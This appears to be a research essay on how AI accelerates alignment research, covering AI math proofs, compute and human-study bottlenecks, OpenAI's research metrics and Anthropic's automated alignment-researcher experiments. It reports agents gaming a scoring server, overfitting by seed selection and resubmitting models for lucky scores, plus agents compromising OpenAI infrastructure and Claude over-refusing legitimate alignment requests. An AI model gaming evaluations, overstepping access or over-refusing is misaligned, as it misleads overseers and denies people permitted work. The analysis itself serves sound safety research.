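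Some of the results were in theoretical computer science, the field to which debate proofs belong. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) mentions an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that is very slightly faster than the standard one. He expects no practical use for it soon, but thinks the ideas in the papers would lead to much more if human mathematicians understood them. Proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty came in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists them among the results of a single ten-day period.

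In the same ten days, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution around 2035.

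Alpöge did more than pose the question. In the note that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes, he writes that he was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to attempt it. Claude then supplied the decisive step and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline also begins with a result that OpenAI had published that day. So an expert and a model needed six weeks once much of the groundwork existed. Dividing 167 years by six weeks would not give a meaningful speed-up, since nobody worked on the problem for all 167 years.

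Checking the proof took about a day. Alpöge had released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. None of these checks requires anyone to understand the argument, and so far nobody, including Alpöge, understands all of it. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages.

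### Problems without an agreed statement

For the Riemann hypothesis, the first of the four checks was finished before the work began. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows how easily this check can go wrong. He gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for whole numbers above zero, a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a, b and c can all be zero, which makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as a statement. About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

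The faulty Fermat statement is false, so Lean would at least have rejected any proof of it. A bad definition in alignment may give a theorem that is true but useless. If someone defines deception as saying what one believes to be false, they might prove that a training method prevents it, and every checker would accept the proof, but the model could still mislead people with true statements. Experts have not agreed on a definition of deception that could serve as Mathlib's statement did, and agreeing on one is much of the problem.

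The results in mathematics therefore count against one part of Africa's forecast and leave another standing. He tentatively expected AI to automate well-scoped theory 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. Eight months on, OpenAI's agents still needed help with, or failed at, more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, while Claude had done much of the work on the most famous open problem in mathematics. Companies publicise their best proofs, and a rate of success on office tasks is a different kind of measure, but theory with an exact statement does not look like the laggard. (Africa had warned that progress might come in sudden bursts.)

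His claim about formalization holds up better, because people had posed nearly all of these questions in advance. In February, Anthropic (2026) repeated a warning from the creators of First Proof, a test made of problems from mathematicians' own research, that most of modern research is finding out what the question is. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Hall and Myers found the same weakness in political science.

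The line between solving a problem and formulating one isn't sharp, though. To prove something as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, someone has to invent intermediate concepts, and Claude invented at least one that its expert partner had not thought of. It could tell the concept was good because the proof went through. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Definitions in alignment have no such final test, but people can partly test them by checking whether they sort clear cases correctly and lead to theorems that weaker definitions don't. Africa thinks better ways to check alignment claims, such as tools that quickly turn a formalization into predictions that experiments can test, would speed up formalization and strategic judgement more than anything else would.

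Several of the year's results also owed more to patience than to new ideas. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said of OpenAI's solution to a geometry problem that AIs can keep going for longer on unpromising routes without getting overwhelmed. Scientific American later reported that an AI proof about covering networks with loops mostly combined methods that people had already tried. Such patience is useful in alignment theory, where a researcher who proposes a definition of scheming would like someone to spend a few years looking for counterexamples.

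Proofs that nobody understands may be more useful in alignment than in mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) complain that correct code often adds little understanding. When Claude verified the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines, Buzzard saw no reason to stop his own slower formalization of a more modern proof. Nobody had doubted the theorem, and mathematicians want ideas they can reuse. A lab that wants to run a debate protocol could rely on a proof that honesty is the winning strategy without understanding it, as long as the theorem describes the lab's actual system. Theorists who are still looking for the right concepts would gain much less from such a proof.

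### AI at work on alignment theory

A start-up called Resolution has used agents to formalize mathematics for singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible errors affects what it learns. The agents formalized the resolution of singularities, a way of smoothing out the points where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. An orchestrating agent then assigned the steps to others. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in model use and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory. In Africa's terms, this was mostly specified execution on a huge scale, since the mathematics was known and a human had settled the plan before the agents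 began carrying it out.

The work on natural latents went further, because the result was new. Wentworth's group wanted to show that if a natural latent involving some randomness exists, there is also one without randomness that is nearly as good. They once thought they had a proof, but two other researchers found a flaw. In 2026 Wentworth's colleague spent about a month trying ways to get language models to write a new proof in Lean, and succeeded. The proof showed that removing the randomness multiplies the total error by at most 1,771, though numerical tests had suggested that the true factor was about 2. Other researchers then used their own agents to bring the proven limit below 7, and a separate computer proof showed that the factor must be more than 2.

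These researchers had the same trouble with statements as the mathematicians. One had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, and could confirm that the new proof settled that version too. Another extended the theorem to more than two observations, then noticed that the proof covered a weaker kind of latent than intended. When somebody asked for a stronger version of the theorem, Claude produced a simple counterexample and proposed a different strengthening that might still hold. Africa expected only modest help with rejecting bad formulations and suggesting better ones. That task was easier here because a person had already chosen the subject and the candidate theorem was either true or false.

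One of the people who lowered the limit said that the problem was not especially important to the wider programme, but that they had spent a great many tokens on it anyway. The problem was attractive because it had an exact target and a visible score, and an agent could work on it overnight. If fast researchers choose their own problems, or if their managers choose by what is easiest to check, much of their thinking could go to questions like this while work on the definitions is put off. Africa also mentions a more mundane obstacle. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude refused too many legitimate requests for alignment research.

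### Is human quality enough?

So far we have assumed that enough good human thinking would solve the theoretical problems. Carlsmith describes a pessimistic scenario in which no amount of research at the level of top human experts is enough to align a superintelligence, even if those experts first build somewhat more capable systems and get their help. In that scenario, making the researchers 50 or even 50,000 times faster would only make them fail sooner.

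The history of philosophy gives this view some support. Carlsmith groups philosophy with futurism and some political debate as fields where people can't rely on experiments or formal proofs and have to judge claims by thinking about them. He considers their record of consensus and clear progress much weaker than that of the sciences, in which he includes mathematics. Philosophers have argued about what knowledge is since Plato. At a speed factor of 50, AI researchers could fit another two thousand years of argument into forty, but if the quality stayed the same, the result might be agreement or just more positions. Part of the difficulty is that people struggle to tell which arguments are good.

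But alignment may not need philosophers to agree. Carlsmith argues in his later essay that people can build safe systems without first settling questions about consciousness, ethics or the whole future. They need AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and you don't need subtle philosophy to see that killing people or lying about one's motives is unacceptable. An AI's idea of honesty could differ somewhat from ours and the AI could still behave honestly in the cases that matter. A safe AI can often ask when it is unsure how a concept applies.

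He makes an exception for manipulation. An advanced AI that helps with alignment research will be in a position to manipulate the people it works with, perhaps in ways they can't follow. Deciding what counts as manipulation is therefore at least one hard conceptual problem that people can't put off until the research is done.

Carlsmith's main answer to the pessimist is to proceed in steps. Human-level researchers would align a system somewhat more capable than they are, which would help align the next, so they would not have to align a superintelligence themselves. At each step, the researchers would be nearly as able as the system they were working on. This weakens the argument from human limits, but every step has to succeed. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others, all ten steps in a series of ten would succeed about 60% of the time. No one has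 stated precisely what it means for one model to align its successor, which is one of Africa's examples of unfinished formalization. He adds that the argument for trusting each step may have to be beyond human ability.

If human-level minds can't manage even the first step, people could try to improve them. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhanced human researchers, including brain emulations. An emulated researcher might keep the original person's human values but would think faster, not better, so emulation would help more with trust than with quality. Enhancement is meant to improve quality as well. Both might take longer to develop than advanced AI, and Carlsmith worries that waiting for them would require more restraint than developers are likely to show. Automated research could help by speeding up work on emulation, or by producing evidence that the problem is too hard, which might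 persuade people to wait.

In mathematics, AI research may already be better than the human quality assumed here. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, describes the Riemann proof as superhuman research and considers it lucky for safety that AI reached this level before it could act with broad autonomy. If the same ability extends to conceptual work, the pessimist's limit on human-level thought would matter less. We can't infer this from the mathematical results, because each came with a test of whether it was correct.

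Nobody knows how much ability alignment demands either. In evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic uses a scale drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. Engineers improved the steam engine largely by tinkering, and if alignment is like that, quick experiments will help more than deep thought. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve, is a matter of thought alone and has defeated people for half a century. (After the Riemann proof, traders on one prediction market put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, a jump that Mowshowitz called an overreaction.)

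Theorists also lack facts about the systems they want to align. Conitzer asks in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* whether researchers move too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and today's language models, and whether "agent" is a good way to think about them. A theory of scheming might assume that a model has one stable objective, but future models may have many shifting ones, or something the word "objective" doesn't fit. A fast researcher could prepare a theory for each possibility, but would still have to wait for someone to build the model and examine it.

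## What does experimental alignment work wait for?

To test whether a new training method makes a model more honest, someone has to write the code, train a model, ask it thousands of questions, and have people judge the answers. A fast, humanlike AI researcher writes the code in a fraction of the usual time. The other steps still wait for chips and human judges, and for access to the model the researcher needs to study, which may not exist yet.

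### Training runs and chips

Reinforcement learning is slow because it runs in rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before it. In each round, the model attempts a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an attempt takes ten minutes and the run needs 1,000 rounds, the attempts alone take about a week, however many the lab runs in parallel. If an attempt takes two hours, as it might when an agent writes and tests software, they take about 12 weeks. Labs can save some time by starting the next batch early with a slightly outdated model, but this makes the training signal less exact.

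The model in training spends part of this wait thinking. Hardware that lets an AI researcher think 50 times faster would also speed up that model's attempts, if the lab could spare enough of that hardware. Compiling software, running test suites and loading websites would still take as long as before. Treating all training time as fixed is therefore a little too pessimistic.

Testing a finished model is easier to speed up because the attempts don't depend on one another, but measuring rare behaviour takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that a model sabotages fewer than one task in 10,000, a lab needs about 30,000 attempts without sabotage. For fewer than one in a million, it needs about three million. If each attempt takes ten minutes and 1,000 run at a time, the smaller test takes five hours and the larger one takes three weeks. Ten times as many chips would cut the larger test to two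 days.

Alignment researchers have to compete for those chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small fraction of the computing power that AI companies spend on research and development. At the Chinese company MiniMax the figure for 2025 was about 12%, leaving out its video models. So the competition comes less from the next big model than from all the other research at the company. (Whether safety work needs less compute than capabilities work is a separate question.)

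Fast AI researchers also use chips. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 60 working days, the median comes to $144,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes growth that few budgets could sustain for long. A lab that moves chips from experiments to agents spends less time on thinking but waits longer for experimental results.

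### Studies with people

Some alignment questions are about people, such as whether a person judging a debate between two AIs will side with the honest one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway the judge. The researchers generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, faulty logic or sheer length.

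The team recruited 400 judges through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each judged one debate, in a session the team expected to last 15 minutes, and the team kept 369 of the judges in its analysis. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

The judging took about 100 hours in total, but many people could do it at once. Each judge earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, for a total of at most $2,000 before any fees to the website. But individual judges couldn't be rushed. The software kept them on each speech for a minimum time, and the team excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute.

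The study also had too few judges to establish that any single trick worked, since only about 80 people judged debates with each one. The estimated shift from faulty logic was 7.1 points. Even if that estimate had stayed the same, the team would have needed more than twice as many judges to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

Recruiting human judges can take longer than the judging itself. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) tested whether readers could tell human writing from AI-assisted writing. Recruiting its 251 judges through advertisements, posts and private messages took three weeks. A website with an existing pool of participants avoids most of that delay until the pool runs low.

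Running experiments side by side saves time only while there are enough people to take part. Google DeepMind ran into that limit when it tested ways for AI to help people check facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of help with no help. The team split its raters into ten groups so that nobody would see more than one version. It asked each group for 256 hours of rating over three days but got an average of 185, because each group had only about 80 active members. In an earlier round without the split, 475 people had taken part.

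The pool shrinks further when a study needs a particular kind of person. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) needed judges with definite views about COVID-19, some mainstream and some sceptical. Recruitment ran in several phases and produced a shortlist of 158 people, 51 of whom went on to judge debates. Finding these judges was most of the work, since the 448 debates in the final data took about 11 minutes each, or roughly an hour and a half per judge.

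Studies that need expert participants take even longer. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared how project ideas from people and from language models turned out when researchers carried them out. Each researcher had three months, and 43 of the 66 finished. Because the work was mostly coding and writing, a fast AI could now do much of it. It could not replace the participants in a study of how human experts cope with AI help.

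People also learn at their own pace. When Jain and colleagues retested their raters after more practice, the raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In the earlier tests, showing them search results and quoted evidence had improved their work on difficult cases. After the extra practice, it made no measurable difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. A lab that tests an oversight method only on beginners could easily adopt one that hinders its experienced staff, so it has to wait for people to gain experience and test the method on them too.

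Human studies also go out of date as models improve. In earlier experiments, judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser, but the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a baseline that was harder to beat, in which the judge talked to a modern frontier model that could choose which answer to defend. Its methods for helping the judge did no better overall than this baseline, and its authors knew of no published method that had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model. A fast researcher could have a follow-up study ready the day a new model came out, but would still have to recruit people again.

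### Models that researchers can't use yet

Researchers outside the big labs often can't test the newest model. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that labs use new models internally before anyone else gets them. An outside team that writes a test in a day may still wait months to run it on the model it was designed for.

Employees can lose access as well. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Compute use for this training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

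On 7 August OpenAI further restricted its Astra models, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by another 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been allocated about a quarter of the chips and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

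A capabilities researcher may lose little by switching to another model, but an alignment researcher who wants to know how Astra behaves can't find out from an older one. Restrictions of this kind have the greatest effect on the most capable systems, whose alignment also matters most. Some safety work did have priority, though. By number of chips used, most of the Astra-class experiments OpenAI ran between 20 July and 6 August were meant to test the new safety and security measures.

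Some of the most important questions in alignment concern models that don't exist yet. Researchers can't experiment on these models, but they have partial substitutes. In "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts use an oversight method to supervise a model that knows more than they do about a subject, and experts then check the result. The non-experts stand in for humanity, and the model for a future AI that knows more than any expert.

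Current experiments show researchers how well an oversight method works at today's gap in ability between judge and model, but that gap will grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its overseer. Researchers can extrapolate that trend in an afternoon, but they can't check whether it holds for a stronger system until that system exists.

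### A 12-week project at 50 times the speed

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether a training method makes a large model more honest with people. Ordinary researchers need six weeks of thinking and coding, then four weeks of training runs, then two weeks of human judging, for a total of 12 weeks. The table shows what happens if the researchers think 50 times faster, then also use small models in place of the large one, and finally also use AI judges in place of people.

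| | Ordinary researchers | Speed factor 50 | With small models too | With AI judges too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and coding | 42 days | 0.8 days | 0.8 days | 0.8 days |
| Training runs | 28 days | 28 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Judging | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | almost none |
| Total | 12 weeks | 6.1 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 4 days |
| Speed-up | 1 | 2 | 4.7 | 22 |

Faster thinking alone halves the project's duration. The rest of the improvement comes from running a different experiment, and the two substitutions speed up the project much more together than separately. If the team kept the large model and replaced only the judges, the project would still take more than four weeks, a 2.9-fold speed-up.

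A team that experiments on small models can be less confident that its results apply to the large one. A small model may not be capable of the behaviour the lab is worried about. For example, a model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave well only during tests, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a model that can tell the difference. Bad behaviour is more informative because it at least shows that the problem can occur.

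The team could train models of several sizes and look for a trend. If the gain in honesty were 20 points in the smallest model, 15 in the next and 10 in the one after that, it would be unwise to expect a big gain in the large model. A steady gain of 20 would be encouraging, though the trend could still break when a larger model acquires a new ability.

A different weakness of AI judges is that they can be less accurate than people on the cases they are least confident about. On the 1,918 statements that Jain and colleagues used, their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. But on the 280 statements where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and asking people about the rest raised overall accuracy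 to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when those people could see the evidence the AI had found.

In the invented project, the AI could also hand about 15% of cases to people. If the judging time shrank in proportion, people would need two days instead of 14, and the project would take about six days, a 14-fold speed-up. That keeps most of the gain and uses people where they help most, as long as the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The saving would be smaller if recruiting took most of the two weeks, since finding 50 suitable people may take nearly as long as finding 300.

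This compromise does not work when researchers are studying human judgement itself. Liu and colleagues used six language models to screen their debates before any person saw them. They kept a manipulated debate only if the trick moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none the other way. The screening helped them choose which debates to test, but it could only show which tricks work on language models. They still needed people to find out how far people could be swayed.

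Training against an AI judge is also risky. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns that machine-made labels can be brittle or exploitable. If the honesty method rewards whatever the judge accepts, the model may learn to satisfy the judge while remaining dishonest. The method will then look successful if the same judge evaluates the result.

A sensible team would try out ideas with small models and AI judges, then test the best one on the large model with human judges. Trying five ideas in turn would take 19 days and the final test another 42, or about two months in all. Ordinary researchers who gave all five ideas the full 12 weeks would need 60 weeks, so the team would be about 7 times faster, and the one result it relies on would still have had the full test. That test would take up more than two-thirds of the two months, and if the idea failed, the team would need another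 six weeks to test its second choice.

### What happened to research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements of how AI is changing research in practice. The measurements cover its whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so they don't measure the speed-up for alignment work separately. Still, alignment researchers use many of the same tools and go through the same stages of research.

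In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains is 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour day. In the November report, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which adds that running time is a poor guide to output quality.

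Most of the agents' effort goes into building and running experiments. OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) reports that the largest increases between late January and early August were in research and infrastructure code, at 198,200 tokens per researcher per day, and technical help and review, at 158,800. High-level planning remained a tiny share of output, partly because plans are shorter than code, so the small share doesn't prove that agents plan badly.

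The technical help has shortened one wait, the time a researcher spends stuck until a colleague is free. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI could tell, they weren't asking other people instead.

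Agents also succeeded more often without human help. Between March and October, their unaided success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of this increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models.

The agents have a 79% success rate at watching training runs, which saves time when a run fails but doesn't make a healthy run finish sooner. If a run crashes at eleven at night and nobody looks until nine the next morning, the team loses ten hours, whereas an agent could notice within minutes. The agents have a 25% success rate at writing the code that serves models. This matters to alignment researchers who want to run a model millions of times, because they need efficient software to do it.

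People remain a source of delay even in work that is all thinking and coding. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed someone to step in. An agent with a speed factor of 50 would finish a six-hour task in about seven minutes. If it had to wait half an hour for one answer, the task would take 37 minutes and the speed-up would fall from 50 to less than 10. Today's agents may lose little from such a pause, but for much faster agents, a wait as short as a colleague's lunch break would be among the longest delays in the project.

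Ideas still came mostly from people, though that may be changing. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The November report also found that researchers' own contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any area. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI linked this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The lab had put more people on the problem, which doesn't mean that each project went faster.

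If waiting limits research, the number of experiments should grow much more slowly than the amount of code, and that seems to have happened. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) compares the charts in OpenAI's November report. Since July, researchers' use of coding tools had increased about tenfold and lines of code per contributor about eightfold. Experiments per researcher, which had reached a record in August, had almost levelled off. OpenAI had warned in its September report that compute was already limiting research and might limit it more as other obstacles shrank.

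OpenAI's staff seem to value a given percentage of their team's compute slightly more than the same percentage of its headcount. Asked a hypothetical question in a survey, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of compute, to keep the best coding agents. This comparison assumes that the two losses would hurt equally.

Grendel1209 used the flat line to question a more optimistic estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Grendel1209 argued that since OpenAI's models are nearly as good, a similar acceleration should be visible at OpenAI too.

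The number of experiments is a weak test of that, because a lab can learn more from the same number. Its researchers may be choosing better experiments, or running larger ones that take no more of their attention. They may also have run out of chips, or lost time to the security restrictions that began in July. If each experiment now uses far more compute than it did in the spring, the number has levelled off mostly because the lab chose to run larger experiments. If each uses about the same, the agents are writing code faster than the lab can test it.

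## What have AI researchers achieved on alignment problems so far?

The clearest evidence of what AI agents can achieve on alignment comes from two experiments in 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave teams of Claude agents an alignment problem and left them to work on it for days. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results themselves. Anthropic calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

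### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

To study on a small scale how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, researchers can train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They call this weak-to-strong supervision. Some of the labels are wrong. If the strong model reproduces every error, it ends up no better than the weak one, but its existing knowledge may help it avoid some of them.

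The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. If the strong model is right 70% of the time after learning from the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

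*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes the April experiment, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better, and a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. Computing and model use for the agents cost about $18,000.

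Each agent worked in an isolated environment, posted its findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code for the others to reuse. In early trials, the researchers found that sharing worked best when they copied every finding into each agent's workspace. Agents that had to query a database mostly searched by keyword and missed results they didn't know to look for.

The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for looking inside the model or changing how much weight each training example gets. These hints were enough to make the agents, all copies of one model, explore different ideas. When the researchers ran nine agents without hints, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their final score was almost triple the human one.

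Detailed instructions about how to work made the agents perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed order of planning, coding and testing, the agents had to carry each idea through to a full experiment. Without that order, they ran a quick, small test first and went further only if it worked.

### How the agents raised the score

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, first searches the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that already separates better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight in training to examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. The method then makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make it confident and consistent. Being consistent means choosing the same reply whichever of the two comes first, since a choice that depends on the order is probably a guess.

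A method called "EM posterior", which scored 0.78, estimates the teacher's error rate on different kinds of examples. It combines these error rates with the student's predictions to estimate how likely each label is to be correct, trains the student on those probabilities, and uses the improved student to revise them. A much simpler method scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them.

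The researchers had expected many of the successful directions to fail. Anthropic suggests that agents that are poor at judging which ideas are promising could compensate by trying many of them. This is plausible when testing a bad idea takes two hours on a small model, but less so when it takes a month of training on a large one.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the second task, checking answers to maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In a third task, judging whether a program was correct, agents ran the program. They also learned to tell which model had written each program, and which models were usually right.

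Agents also exploited the server that scored their work. An agent could change its answer to one test question, submit again, and see from the new score which answer was correct. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, one agent trained many versions of the same student with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

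None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work, but agents in the experiment could submit as often as they liked. This makes the 0.97 result hard to trust, because even honest researchers who can check their test score hundreds of times will end up choosing methods that happen to suit that test.

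### Did the methods work elsewhere?

As a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the best methods to maths and programming tasks that the methods weren't developed for. They adjusted only the methods' settings. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, which was still about double the human score. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on programming. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much weaker for code.

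The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The model improved by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. But in the technical account, Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior, which had scored 0.78. They tried only one simple way of asking Claude which reply it preferred, and suspect that a better way might have helped. We therefore don't know whether the agents' best methods would work on a production model.

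### Why there is no speed-up to report

The agents took five days and the people took seven, but these figures don't give a speed-up because the agents began with the people's tuned methods, at a PGR of 0.23 rather than zero. Nobody knows what PGR the two people would have reached with five more days, or how long the agents would have taken without those methods.

There were also nine agents, who could work through the night, and only two people. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The people were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

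Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. For that to happen, agents would rarely have to need one another's results. Runs take up to two hours, so an agent that uses each run's results to plan the next can complete only a few in an afternoon, however many other agents there are.

### Ten alignment failures

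In August, Chen and colleagues reported a larger experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten common kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the unseen benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback in a conversation |
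| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Grabs advantages covertly or harmfully | A new set of text games |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
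| Social bias | Lets someone's group affect what it writes | Stories and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | A different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a score instead of the real goal | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five other agents then spent up to 48 hours developing methods, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its idea, so it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude checked the code. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one H200, an AI chip. It couldn't train the small model to copy Claude or any other stronger model, so the improvement had to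 come from the method.

Agents improved their score on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these percentages. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives a score of 20%. Closing 90% of one and none of the other gives zero, so an agent could not score well by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

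This setup prevented most of the April tricks, because agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions. The researchers still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also improved the model on the unseen benchmark. The improvement persisted when the researchers used methods from near the top to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The models also behaved better in almost all of the audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the model's response.

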